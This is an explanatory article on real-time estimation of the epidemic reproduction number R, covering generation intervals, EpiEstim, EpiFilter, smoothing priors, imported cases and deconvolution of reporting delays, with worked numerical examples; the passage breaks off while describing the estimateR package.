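# Real-time estimation of epidemic reproduction numbers, and whether the methods carry over to AI research feedback

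## What the effective reproduction number is and why its data arrive late

The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infected person causes under the conditions of a given day. Those conditions include how many people are still susceptible, how often people meet, which variant is circulating and what public health measures are in force. An epidemic grows while R is above one and shrinks while R is below one. Epidemiologists used reproduction numbers long before 2020, but the COVID-19 pandemic made them widely known. The British government published an estimate of R every week, and Jewell and Lewnard (2021) note that authorities in various places used it as a criterion for lifting and reimposing restrictions.

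Analysts can't observe R directly, so they infer it from counts of positive tests, hospital visits or deaths. Those counts reflect infections that happened days or weeks earlier.

### R and the basic reproduction number

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people an infected person infects when the whole population is susceptible, behaviour is normal and no control measures are in place. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) dates the first definition of R0 to 1925. Epidemiologists use R0 to judge whether a new pathogen could cause a large outbreak. Once an outbreak is under way, R0 describes current transmission poorly because people gain immunity and change their behaviour.

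In the simplest epidemic models, with behaviour unchanged, R equals R0 multiplied by the share of the population still susceptible. If R0 is 4 and half the population is immune, R is 2. Measures that reduce contact lower R further. In *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, Pellis, Birrell and colleagues (2022) also define a control reproduction number, which accounts for control measures but not immunity. In their example, R0 is 4 and measures halve transmission, so the control reproduction number is 2. Once more than half the population is immune, R drops below one and the epidemic declines. If the measures are then lifted, it grows again unless more than 75% of people are immune.

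### Why one is the threshold

The reason is easiest to see by counting in generations, each made up of the people the previous one infected. If R stays at 1.2, 100 infected people infect 120, who infect 144, who infect about 173. If R stays at 0.8, they infect 80, who infect 64, who infect about 51. If R is exactly 1, each generation is the same size as the last. A fall in R from 1.1 to 0.9 therefore ends an epidemic's growth, while a larger fall from 2.5 to 2.0 only slows it.

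R does not measure how many people are infected. The UK Health Security Agency's last bulletin to include the figures, *The R value and growth rate* (2022), gives the example of R equal to one with either 100,000 or 1,000 people infected. R alone also does not determine how fast an epidemic spreads. Two diseases can both have an R of 2 while one takes days to pass from person to person and the other takes years.

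### The generation interval and the renewal equation

The generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes, links R to calendar time. CDC's *Rt*, a modelling handbook chapter from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives a simple example in which someone catches the disease on Monday and infects another person on Friday, so the interval is four days. Intervals vary between pairs of people, so analysts use a distribution, w, whose weights add up to one. The first weight is the share of onward infections that happen one day after the infector's own infection, the second is the share that happen after two days, and so on.

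Estimates of w come from contact tracing and household studies. Investigators can usually date symptoms better than infections, so they often record the serial interval, the time between the infector's first symptoms and those of the person infected, instead of the generation interval, the time between the two infections. According to Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, the two intervals have the same mean but usually different variances. A serial interval can even be negative, when the second person falls ill first. Champredon and Dushoff (2015) write in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* that the intervals tracers observe also differ from the intrinsic distribution that a model requires. In a growing epidemic, for example, many infectors caught the disease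 only recently and their later transmissions have yet to happen, so short intervals are over-represented. Isolating sick people also shortens the observed intervals by preventing late transmission.

With w in hand, the renewal equation ties today's infections to past ones:

I(t) = R(t) × [w(1) × I(t−1) + w(2) × I(t−2) + w(3) × I(t−3) + …]

Here I(t) is the number of new infections on day t. The sum in brackets is the total infectiousness, Λ. It adds up past infections, weighting each by how infectious people are that long after being infected. Dividing I(t) by Λ gives R.

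Take a disease with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on the last three days, and suppose that 100 people caught it yesterday, 90 the day before and 80 the day before that. Total infectiousness is 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 80, which comes to 20 + 45 + 24 = 89. If 110 people catch the disease today, R is 110/89, or about 1.24. Today's count is only 10% above yesterday's, but most of the people now passing the disease on caught it when daily infections were lower, so each of them must be causing more than 1.1 new infections on average. (In practice a single day's ratio is noisy, and analysts usually pool several days in a window.)

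The estimate of R depends on the weights. With a shorter generation interval, say weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, total infectiousness rises to 93 and R falls to about 1.18. Gostic and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated epidemics, where assuming too long an interval moved estimates of R further from one and assuming too short an interval moved them closer. The errors were smallest when the true R was near one, which helps if the main question is whether R is above or below one. But a wrong interval can still badly distort estimates of how many new infections each infection causes.

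The generation interval also links R to the epidemic growth rate, k, the exponential rate at which daily infections rise or fall. For intervals that follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the formula k = b(R^(1/a) − 1). When R is one, k is zero for any a and b, so infections hold steady. For influenza, CDC assumes a gamma distribution with a mean of 3.5 days and a standard deviation of 2.1 days, so an R of 1.2 means growth of roughly 5% a day. Doubling the mean interval while keeping the same shape would halve the growth rate for the same R.

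### Transmission today and the people infected today

"The number of people an infected person infects" can mean two things, because infecting others takes time and conditions may change during that time. *Estimating Individual and Household Reproduction Numbers in an Emerging Epidemic* (Fraser, 2007) distinguishes them. The instantaneous reproduction number is the average number of people someone infected today would infect if today's conditions lasted. The case or cohort reproduction number is the average number of people each person infected today will actually infect, including the effect of any changes in conditions.

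A lockdown shows the difference between the instantaneous and cohort numbers. Keep the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and suppose that a lockdown starting on Thursday immediately halves transmission. The instantaneous number is 1.5 on Wednesday and 0.75 on Thursday. But people infected on Wednesday do all their infecting from Thursday onwards, so the cohort number for Wednesday is already 0.75. People infected on Tuesday do a fifth of their infecting before the lockdown, so their cohort number is 0.9. The cohort number is about 1.28 for Monday and 1.5 for Sunday and earlier. Because the cohort number falls over the three days before the lockdown, anyone who mistook it for the instantaneous number would conclude that transmission had begun to fall before the lockdown took effect.

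The cohort number has a more basic drawback in real time because it depends on later infections. To calculate Wednesday's value in the example, an analyst needs the infections of Thursday, Friday and Saturday. Cauchemez, Boëlle and colleagues (2006) observed in *Real-time Estimates in Early Detection of SARS* that epidemiologists had until then estimated reproduction numbers only in retrospect, for periods from which all the secondary cases had been detected. The instantaneous number needs only infections up to the present.

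Gostic and colleagues compared the instantaneous and cohort reproduction numbers in a simulated epidemic in which R0 started at 2.0, fell to 0.8 as measures came in and rose to 1.15 as they were partly lifted. They cut the data off at day 150 to mimic an ongoing epidemic. When every infection was observed as it occurred, an estimator of the instantaneous number accurately tracked even abrupt changes, up to the last day. Even without reporting delays, the standard estimator of the cohort number was too low at the end of the series, because it counts later infections that were not yet in the data. Extensions can adjust for this, and the cohort number remains useful for retrospective analysis, such as comparing how much different age groups spread a disease. The instantaneous number has become the usual choice for monitoring, and it is normally what R means without a qualifier.

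### How one infection reaches the data

The renewal equation takes daily infections as its input, and no health service has that series. By the averages in CDC's *Behind the Model*, which documents how the agency estimates R, someone who catches COVID-19 on the 1st of the month develops symptoms around the 5th. If the illness is bad enough, the person goes to a hospital emergency department around the 9th and is tested there. The laboratory may take a few days to return the result, and someone may have to review the diagnosis. The hospital then has to send the record to the health department, which might have it on the 11th. CDC publishes its estimates weekly, so it can take up to seven more days for a published estimate to include this infection.

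The timing differs for other diseases. The table gives CDC's assumptions, in days, about the delay from infection to an emergency department visit. The last row divides this delay by the mean generation interval.

| | COVID-19 | Influenza | RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation interval, mean | 2.9 | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Infection to symptoms | 4.2 (mean) | 1.6 (mean) | 4.4 (median) |
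| Symptoms to emergency visit | 4.2 (mean) | 3.5 (mean) | 3.4 (median) |
| Infection to emergency visit, mean | 8.4 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Delay in generation intervals | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

RSV has the longest delay in days, but COVID-19 has by far the longest relative to the time between one generation of infections and the next. By the time a COVID-19 patient reaches the emergency department, nearly three more generations of infection have passed. If R stayed at 1.2, daily infections would by then be about 70% higher than on the day the patient was infected.

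CDC uses emergency visits partly because they appear early, whereas deaths may not appear in the data until weeks or months after infection. The British estimates drew on hospital admissions, intensive care admissions and deaths, among other sources, and UKHSA warned that such data take up to three weeks to reflect a change in transmission. Surveys of how many contacts people have can show a change within about a week, but they rely on self-reports and on assumptions about how contacts lead to infections.

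Many infections are never reported. Some people have no symptoms, some test at home and tell no one, and some stay in bed until they recover. Goldwasser and colleagues cite an estimate that only 13% of COVID-19 infections up to September 2020 appeared in the case counts.

All this distorts the counts in three ways. First, delay shifts infections to later dates and spreads them out, because people vary widely in how long they take to appear in the data. For COVID-19, the time from symptoms to emergency visit has a standard deviation of 6.3 days, larger than its mean, so a sharp change in infections appears as a gradual change in hospital visits. Second, the most recent counts are incomplete because some visits have not yet been reported. This is called right truncation, and it makes the last few days look low even when the epidemic is steady. Third, the ascertainment rate, which is the share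 of infections that ever enter the data, can change. A low but constant rate leaves R unchanged. If health services had found only half the infections in the earlier example, the calculation would be 55/44.5, which is still 1.24. But if the rate rises because testing expands, the higher counts can be mistaken for a rise in infections.

### What a decision-maker wants from the estimate

*A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of researchers and public health practitioners and lists the questions people use R to answer: whether the flu season has started, whether the current COVID-19 wave has peaked, and whether things will get better or worse in the next few weeks. Hospital managers need the answers to plan staff and supplies, and governments need them to decide whether to tighten or loosen restrictions.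 These are mostly questions about whether R is now above or below one. A government that has just introduced a measure also needs to know whether it worked.

In *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*, CDC classifies the trend in an area's infections by the probability that R exceeds one. Infections are "growing" if that probability is above 90%, "likely growing" from 75% to 90%, "likely declining" from 10% to 25%, and "declining" below 10%. Between 25% and 75% they are "not changing", a slightly unfortunate label because it covers both an epidemic that is known to be flat and one whose direction is unclear from the data.

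A probability of this kind is most useful when it describes the present, and during the pandemic the official figures often did not. In a statement since released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, SPI-M-O (2025), the modelling group that advised the British government, put R for the UK at between 1.3 and 1.5. The group cautioned that the estimate could not yet fully reflect changes in the past two to three weeks, "including any impact from the measures recently announced", so ministers could not use it to tell whether those measures were working. Another official notice, *Government publishes changes to growth rates and R value*, reported early signs that R might be rising, which the published estimates did not yet show. UKHSA's final bulletin, published on 23 December 2022, gave a range of 1.0 to 1.2 for England. Given the lag the agency described, that range reflected transmission in roughly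 the first nine days of the month.

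## Estimating R from a series of infections

Even if an analyst knows how many people caught the disease on each day up to the present, the ratio of one day's infections to total infectiousness is a noisy estimate of R. In *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics*, Cori, Ferguson and colleagues (2013) pooled several days to reduce the noise and calculated a margin of error. They released the method as a spreadsheet and as EpiEstim, a package for the statistical language R.

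### From counts to a distribution for R

EpiEstim treats each day's infections as a draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is R × Λ. A Poisson distribution describes the number of events that happen independently of one another. Its variance equals its mean, so if the expected number of infections is 100, the actual number will usually lie between about 80 and 120.

The method also assumes that R stays constant over a window of several days ending today. The probability of the counts in the window is then the product of the daily Poisson probabilities. Leaving out the factors that don't involve R, this is proportional to

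R^(I_W) × e^(−Λ_W × R)

where I_W is the number of infections in the window and Λ_W is total infectiousness summed over the same days. Only these two totals matter. It makes no difference to the estimate how the infections are spread among the days of the window.

The calculation is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior distribution, which expresses what values of R are plausible before anyone looks at the counts. Cori and colleagues chose a gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers. With shape a and rate c, it is proportional to R^(a−1) × e^(−cR). Multiplying the prior by the probability of the counts gives

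R^(a + I_W − 1) × e^(−(c + Λ_W) × R)

The posterior distribution, which describes what values of R are plausible given the counts, is another gamma distribution, with shape a + I_W and rate c + Λ_W. Its mean is (a + I_W)/(c + Λ_W) and its standard deviation is √(a + I_W)/(c + Λ_W). The prior has the same effect as adding a to the window's infection count and c to its total infectiousness.

EpiEstim's default prior has a = 1 and c = 0.2, so its mean and standard deviation are both 5. Suppose that 110 people were infected during the window and that Λ_W is 100. The posterior has shape 111 and rate 100.2, so its mean is about 1.11 and its standard deviation about 0.105. The 95% credible interval, which is the central 95% of the distribution, runs from about 0.91 to 1.32. The epidemic is probably growing, but it could be shrinking. If the number of infections and Λ_W were both ten times larger,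 the mean would hardly change and the interval would narrow to about 1.04 to 1.17.

The prior had almost no effect in that example because the counts were large, but it matters when they are small. With 4 infections against an infectiousness of 5, simple division gives 0.8, while the posterior mean is 5/5.2, or 0.96. If infections stop, Λ_W shrinks towards zero and the estimate rises back towards the prior mean of 5. *Real-time estimation of the epidemic reproduction number*, a review of such methods, explains that the high default mean keeps the estimate from falling below one unless the data support it, but can cause overestimates when incidence is low. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* instead used a prior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, which would give an estimate of 0.80 in the example with 4 infections.

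The credible interval accounts only for Poisson variation in the number of new infections. If a few people infect many others, counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows and the interval is too narrow. In the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, Cori and colleagues estimated that R reached 12.2 in the third week, with an interval of 10.0 to 14.7. That peak coincided with a known superspreading event, so it was a poor indication of how the disease would spread in an ordinary week.

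### Choosing the window

The posterior's standard deviation divided by its mean is 1/√(a + I_W), so precision depends on the number of infections in the window. With the default prior, getting the relative error down to 30% takes 11 infections, 20% takes 24 and 10% takes 99. A town with ten infections a day would need a ten-day window for 10% error, while a country with thousands could use a single day if chance were the only source of noise. In their web appendix, Cori and colleagues recommend starting only after a full window and one mean serial interval have passed and at least 12 cases have appeared. For the 1972 smallpox outbreak in Kosovo, with a mean serial interval of about 22 days, that meant waiting as long as four weeks.

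A longer window makes the estimate more precise but slower to react. The estimate is roughly an average of R over the window, so days before a change keep influencing it. Suppose R drops overnight from 1.5 to 0.75 and total infectiousness is about the same every day. Without random variation, the estimate would fall below one on the first day after the change with a one-day window, on the fifth day with a seven-day window, and on the tenth with a fourteen-day window.

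Cori and colleagues compared window lengths on data from the 1918 influenza epidemic in Baltimore. Estimates from one-day windows varied so much that it was hard to see any trend. Four-week windows gave smooth curves and narrow intervals, but the estimate of R fell below one later than with shorter windows. They judged one week a good compromise for these data. With one-week windows, the estimate fell below one on day 43, about three days after the start of the social distancing that an earlier analysis had credited with the decline.

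Some of the delay comes from how the estimates are dated. EpiEstim assigns each estimate to the last day of its window, although the estimate describes the whole window. Gostic and colleagues recommend using the middle day instead. This dates changes in R more accurately, but with a seven-day window the newest estimate is then for three days ago. They accept this gap because it reflects how little can be inferred from the data about the last few days.

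They also suggest choosing the window length that best forecasts infections. For each candidate length, the analyst estimates R from the data up to each past day and forecasts the next day's infections. This guards against fitting noise, but the length that forecasts best may not give the best estimate of R.

In practice, window lengths vary considerably. The worldwide SARS-CoV-2 monitoring project used three days. *Monitoring the reproductive number of COVID-19 in France* used seven, after first smoothing the daily counts. *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* used fourteen days with EpiEstim's default prior. Its data were weekly, so the analysts spread each week's count evenly over its days and took a 14-day rolling average before running EpiEstim. Each estimate therefore mixes nearly four weeks of data. The credible interval depends only on the totals,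 so smoothing the counts beforehand doesn't widen it.

### Alternatives to a fixed window

A window weights all days inside it equally and ignores the rest. A more natural assumption is that today's R is probably close to yesterday's, and a little less close to last week's.

*Improved estimation of time-varying reproduction numbers at low case incidence* (Parag, 2021) introduced EpiFilter, an algorithm that builds on this assumption. EpiFilter models R as a random walk, in which each day's value is the previous day's value plus a random step. The step has a standard deviation of η√R, where the analyst sets η. With η at 0.1, as in Parag's simulations, an R near one typically changes by about 0.1 a day.

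The algorithm divides the range of possible values of R into a fine grid, 2,000 points between 0.01 and 10 in those simulations, and gives each point a probability. It begins with equal probabilities and then repeats two steps every day:

1. Prediction: it spreads each point's probability over nearby points, to allow for the random step since yesterday.
2. Correction: it multiplies each point's probability by the Poisson probability of today's count if R had that value, then rescales the results to add up to one.

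A grid of three values illustrates the correction. Suppose that after the prediction step R is 0.8 with probability 25%, 1.0 with probability 50% and 1.2 with probability 25%. Total infectiousness is 100, and 115 people catch the disease today. A count of 115 is very unlikely if the expected number is 80, fairly likely if it is 100 and even more likely if it is 120. After the correction, the probabilities of the three R values are under 0.1%, 43% and 57%, respectively.

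These steps produce a filtered estimate, which uses data only up to the day it describes. EpiFilter can then work backwards from the last day, using later data to revise each earlier estimate into a smoothed estimate. Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, note that the smoothed estimate has an average squared error no larger than the filtered one, and sometimes much smaller. For the latest day the two are identical, because there are no later data.

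Parag compared EpiFilter with methods including EpiEstim on 200 simulated epidemics in each of six scenarios, with R rising and falling in different ways. EpiFilter's squared error was on average at most half that of the next best method, and often a tenth. But EpiFilter's estimates were smoothed, so they used later data, and EpiEstim's were not. The difference therefore overstates how much EpiFilter would improve a health department's estimates in real time. In forecasts of the next day's infections, where both methods used only past data, EpiFilter did slightly worse than a version of EpiEstim with its window tuned for forecasting. EpiFilter's real-time advantage is clearest when infections are scarce. After a week without cases, a seven-day window holds little information and EpiEstim's estimate drifts back to its prior, whereas EpiFilter still uses data from earlier weeks.

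A related approach places a Gaussian process prior on the logarithm of R. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, so the analyst can specify how smooth the path of R should be. Using the logarithm keeps R positive and makes a doubling as large a step as a halving. Sebastian and Minin (2025), in *Gaussian Process Priors with Markov Properties for Effective Reproduction Number Inference*, compared several versions:

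- A random walk on log R is simple and flexible, but its paths are jagged and its credible intervals can be wider than necessary.
- An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is a random walk with a pull towards a chosen value, here R = 1. It suits endemic diseases, for which R hovers around one, but the strength of the pull is hard to choose.
- Integrated Brownian motion lets the slope of log R wander instead of log R itself, which makes for smooth curves that tend to continue in their current direction.
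- EpiNow2, a popular package that also models unseen infections, uses an approximation to a smooth Gaussian process. The approximation has settings of its own that are hard to interpret.

In their simulations, integrated Brownian motion performed as well as or better than the random walk and the EpiNow2-style prior for retrospective estimates. For real-time estimates, it was about as good as the EpiNow2-style prior and more precise than the random walk, and it was more likely to correctly identify rising transmission. This is as one would expect, because the prior carries the recent trend forward, which could also make it overshoot when R suddenly stops rising.

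Splines are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. A smoothing spline balances closeness to the data against a penalty on the square of the curve's bending. The French analysts used cubic smoothing splines to remove random daily variation and weekend effects from their counts. The method is quick and needs no model of transmission. However, the squared penalty is larger for one sharp bend than for the same turn made gradually, so the spline spreads a sharp bend over several days. A curve fitted retrospectively may therefore start to turn before a sudden lockdown began.

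Trend filtering replaces the squares with absolute values. For a curve made of straight lines, the penalty is the sum over all days of |θ(t+1) − 2θ(t) + θ(t−1)|, where θ could be log R. One sharp bend adds no more to this penalty than many slight bends that add up to the same change of slope, so the fitted curve is straight for long stretches and bends at a few dates. This suits an epidemic in which transmission occasionally changes abruptly. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (Goldwasser, 2026) uses trend filtering to estimate how the risk of death among hospital patients changes over time, with extra smoothing for the most recent days. ConvRt, a method for R in the same dissertation, also combines polynomial curves with extra smoothing at the end. On COVID-19 and influenza data, it predicted about as well as leading methods in a fraction of the computing time.

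With all these methods, the analyst still has to decide how quickly R can change, by setting the window in EpiEstim, η in EpiFilter, the prior's parameters in a Gaussian process, or the penalty weight in a spline or trend filter. This choice matters most at the end of a series, where estimates lack the later data that help limit the error from a poor choice in the middle.

### The Wallinga–Teunis method and the latest days

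Wallinga and Teunis's 2004 method estimates the cohort reproduction number by dividing responsibility for each case among the earlier cases that could have caused it. An earlier case's share is the generation-interval weight for the time between the two cases, divided by the sum of the weights for all the candidates. The sum of a person's shares estimates how many people they infected. In practice, the method usually uses symptom dates and the serial interval.

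Suppose a disease has weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and there are 100 infections every day, so that R is one. People infected three days ago have received all their shares, and their estimate is correctly 1.0. Those infected two days ago have received only 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, those infected yesterday 0.2, and those infected today nothing. The estimates therefore fall from 1.0 to zero over the last three days, even though the epidemic is steady. Cori and colleagues' web appendix shows the same artificial fall to zero in simulated epidemics with a constant R of 2.5.

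An analyst can correct for this by dividing each estimate by the share of transmission that should have happened so far. Yesterday's estimate of 0.2, divided by a share of 0.2, gives 1.0 again. But the division also multiplies any error in yesterday's estimate by five, and for today the calculation is zero divided by zero. For diseases with long intervals, estimates for the most recent weeks are unreliable.

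The cohort method is more useful once an outbreak is over. In the Kosovo smallpox outbreak, the cohort number peaked in the week ending on day 15 and the instantaneous number in the week ending on day 38. The cohort number identifies the people who spread the disease, a first generation of cases who fell ill around day 15. The instantaneous number peaked about one serial interval later, when their contacts fell ill.

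### What a wrong generation interval does

EpiEstim, EpiFilter and the Wallinga–Teunis method all take the distribution w as given. The effect of an error in w is easiest to see in an epidemic that grows or shrinks at a steady rate k. Infections s days ago were then e^(−ks) times today's. Putting this into the renewal equation and dividing both sides by today's infections gives

1 = R × [w(1) × e^(−k) + w(2) × e^(−2k) + w(3) × e^(−3k) + …]

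*How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) uses this relation to explain why epidemiologists had several competing formulas for converting growth rates into R. Each formula assumes a different distribution of generation intervals. If everyone infects others exactly T days after being infected, R = e^(kT). If intervals follow an exponential distribution with mean T, in which short intervals are the most common, R = 1 + kT. For a given growth rate and mean interval, the fixed interval gives the highest possible R.

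The table applies these formulas to an epidemic shrinking by about 5% a day, one holding steady and one growing by about 5% a day.

| Growth rate k, per day | R, fixed interval of 5 days | R, fixed interval of 7 days | R, exponential intervals with a mean of 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.35 |

The middle row is the same for any generation interval because, when k is zero, the bracket is the sum of the weights, which is one. When k is positive, every term in the bracket is smaller than its weight, so the bracket is below one and R is above one. When k is negative, the reverse holds. Using the wrong generation interval therefore can't make a steadily growing epidemic look like a shrinking one, but it does make the estimate of R too high or too low.

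The level of R still matters for some decisions. To stop growth, measures must cut transmission by 1 − 1/R, which is about 22% if R is 1.28 and about 30% if R is 1.42. Wallinga and Lipsitch give a more extreme example from hepatitis C. With growth of about 10% a year and a mean interval of 20 years, R is 2.9 by the linear formula and 6.8 by the exponential one. The gap is smaller for influenza, which has short intervals. For the 1918 pandemic in American cities, growth of 0.20 a day gave values of R between 1.57 and 1.77, and the distribution of intervals observed in Japanese households gave 1.73.

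*Dagpunar RSS Discussion Contribution to Special topic on R Session 1* calculates R for two coronavirus variants on 15 May 2021, using six published estimates of the generation interval with means from 3.0 to 6.8 days. R ranged from 1.17 to 1.51 for the Delta variant and from 0.70 to 0.82 for the Alpha variant, so Delta was growing and Alpha was shrinking under all six. But the estimates of how much more transmissible Delta was than Alpha ranged from 43% to 115%, because a longer generation interval raised R for Delta and lowered it for Alpha.

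When growth is not steady, using the wrong generation interval can change the date on which the estimated R crosses one. Suppose that daily infections were 80, 90 and 100 over the past three days and are 95 today. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, starting with yesterday, total infectiousness is 89 and R is 1.07. If the interval is much shorter, with weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, total infectiousness is 97.5 and R is 0.97. If infections fall to 90 tomorrow, R is 0.94 with either set of weights, so the wrong interval moves the crossing by only a day.

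EpiEstim can also average over a range of possible intervals. Cori and colleagues tried this on the Baltimore data, with mean intervals between 1 and 4.2 days centred on 2.6. The credible intervals widened, and the central estimates moved by 3% or less. This small change doesn't show that the central estimates were right because, as Gostic and colleagues point out, adding uncertainty around a wrong interval widens the range for R without moving its centre towards the true value.

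### Infections imported from outside

Imported infections can move an estimate of R across one even when the generation interval is correct. Someone who caught the disease abroad should not count as the result of local transmission. The basic version of EpiEstim assumes no cases are imported and attributes every infection to an earlier one in the data.

In the earlier example, a window with 110 infections and a total infectiousness of 100 gave an estimate of 1.11. If 30 of the 110 people caught the disease abroad, only the other 80 infections happened locally. The 30 still contribute to total infectiousness, because they can infect others after they arrive. The posterior mean falls to 81/100.2, or about 0.81, so local transmission is shrinking and arrivals are keeping the number of infections up.

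The distortion is greatest when there are few local infections, as at the beginning or end of an outbreak. In a Pennsylvania school during the 2009 influenza pandemic, two late cases raised Cori and colleagues' estimate of R from 0.2 to 0.9. They thought both children had probably caught the disease outside the school.

If arrivals go into quarantine, the estimate of R can be too low even when the count of new infections excludes imported cases. Quarantined arrivals infect fewer people than local cases do, so giving them full weight overstates total infectiousness. Suppose imported cases account for 40 of the 100 units of infectiousness in the example, and quarantine cuts their transmission to a quarter of the normal level. Total infectiousness is then 60 + 10 = 70, and the estimate of R for people outside quarantine is 81/70.2, or about 1.15. Creswell, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in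 *Heterogeneity in the onwards transmission risk between local and imported cases*, report that such differences affect estimates of R in practice.

*Accounting for Imported Cases in Estimating the Time-Varying Reproductive Number* estimated separate reproduction numbers for local and imported cases in Hong Kong early in the COVID-19 pandemic, allowing for imperfect contact tracing. The number for local cases rose above one in late March 2020, which other commonly used methods did not detect. Separating the two groups requires knowing where people caught the disease, which daily case totals don't show.

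## Working back from reports to infection dates

EpiEstim needs daily infection counts, but analysts usually have only reports, such as positive tests or hospital admissions, and many enter these as if they were infections. The resulting estimate of R lags behind the true value and makes sharp changes look gradual.

### Treating reports as infections

Let d(k) be the share of reported infections that enter the data k days after infection. Each day's reports are then a mixture of infections from earlier days. If an analyst puts reports into the renewal equation in place of infections, the estimate of R for day t comes out as

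[d(1) × Λ(t−1) × R(t−1) + d(2) × Λ(t−2) × R(t−2) + …] / [d(1) × Λ(t−1) + d(2) × Λ(t−2) + …]

This is an average of R on earlier days, with more weight on days when total infectiousness, Λ, was high and the delay since then is common. When R has been constant for several weeks, the average equals the current R, so the delay causes no error.

Suppose the delay is equally likely to be 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 days, R drops from 1.5 to 0.75 on 10 March, and total infectiousness is about the same every day. The estimate stays at 1.5 until 15 March. It is 1.35 on the 16th, 1.20 on the 17th, 1.05 on the 18th, 0.90 on the 19th and 0.75 from the 20th. The estimate falls below 1 nine days after R does, and it spreads the overnight drop over five days.

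Goldwasser and colleagues ran EpiEstim on unadjusted reports from a simulated epidemic in which R swung between about 0.4 and 2.4 and the delay from infection to report averaged seven days. The estimates were wrong by 0.30 on average. Part of the error arose because EpiEstim estimates R over a seven-day window and assigns the result to the window's last day.

### Shifting dates and subtracting random delays

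One remedy is to move the estimates back by the mean delay, which is eight days in the March example. The estimate then falls below one on 11 March, only a day late. But the fall still takes five days, and it now seems to begin on 8 March, two days before transmission changed. Someone studying a lockdown that started on 10 March might conclude that people had changed their behaviour before it began. The shift also leaves the last eight days without an estimate. Shifting works fairly well when delays are short and similar from person to person, but less well for deaths, which follow infection after long and variable delays.

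During the COVID-19 pandemic, some analysts instead drew a random delay for each report and subtracted it from the report date. This spreads the estimated infection dates too widely, because the report dates already reflect the variation in people's delays and the subtraction adds it a second time. Suppose 100 people catch the disease on the same day and their reports arrive over five days, 20 a day. After the subtraction, their estimated infection dates cover nine days. About 20 people are assigned the correct date, and the number falls by about 4 with each day further from it in either direction.

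In general, subtracting a random delay from each report date gives estimated dates whose errors have a standard deviation √2 times that of the delay. With CDC's standard deviation of 6.3 days for the delay between COVID-19 symptoms and an emergency visit, the errors in the symptom dates would have a standard deviation of about 8.9 days. The extra blurring hides weekend dips in reporting, but it also hides real peaks and turning points.

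Subtraction can also make a steady epidemic seem to end. Suppose 100 people are infected every day and the delays are the same as in the March example. The reports received so far would then give 100 infections ten days ago, 60 eight days ago, 20 six days ago and none since.

The method's basic mistake is to draw delays from the same distribution whether infections are rising or falling. When infections are rising quickly, recent infections outnumber older ones, so a larger share of today's reports than usual have short delays. Dating the infections correctly requires knowing how many people were infected on each earlier day, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate.

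### Why deconvolution needs smoothing

Deconvolution estimates the daily infections that, once spread out by the delay, would produce the observed reports. It can in principle recover a sharp change that shifting would leave blurred, but small random variations in the reports can cause very large errors in the estimated infections.

Take a disease for which 40% of reports arrive one day after infection and 60% arrive after two days. Then

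reports today = 0.4 × infections yesterday + 0.6 × infections two days ago

An analyst who knows how many people were infected two days ago can solve this equation for yesterday's infections, then repeat the calculation each day. Suppose 100 people are infected every day, and 100 cases are reported every day except one, when the count is 104. The calculation gives the following results.

| Day of report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
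|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 104 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Calculated infections on the previous day | 110 | 85 | 123 | 66 | 151 | 24 | 214 | −71 |

The arithmetic is correct, and these infections reproduce the reports exactly. Each error is 1.5 times as large as the last and has the opposite sign, so four extra reports lead to a negative number of infections a week later.

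The delay between infection and report smooths out rapid changes in infections. If infections alternated between 120 and 80, reports would alternate between 96 and 104. Random variation in a count of 100 is typically about 10, so an analyst could hardly tell these reports from those of a steady epidemic. Very different infection curves fit the reports almost equally well, so the analyst needs some other reason to choose among them.

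The usual reason for preferring a smoother curve is that infections probably change smoothly. In *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021) chose the infection curve that minimised the sum of two terms: the squared differences between actual and expected reports, and a trend-filtering penalty on the curve's wiggles. In the example, a steady 100 infections a day is slightly off on a few reports but has no penalty, so its sum is lower than the zigzag's. To set the strength of the penalty, they left out every third day's infections, filled each gap with the average of its neighbours and checked how well the result predicted the reports.

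Deconvolution also requires a good estimate of the delay, which can be hard to get. Jahja and colleagues worked back only as far as the onset of symptoms, using CDC's records of individual patients. More than half of the records had no symptom date, and Texas was almost entirely missing, so they had to assume the same delay for the whole country. Recent records also make delays look too short, because someone who fell ill three days ago can be in the records only if the report took three days or less. The researchers corrected for this by estimating the frequency of long delays from older cases.

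### estimateR

A common way to deconvolve is to start with a guess and improve it repeatedly. Scire, Huisman and colleagues (2023), in *estimateR*, describe a package that does this. It builds on the method in *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*. After smoothing the reports, the package:

1. shifts them back in time as an initial guess at infections, and extends the last growth rate to fill the gap at the end
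2. calculates how many reports these infections should produce each day
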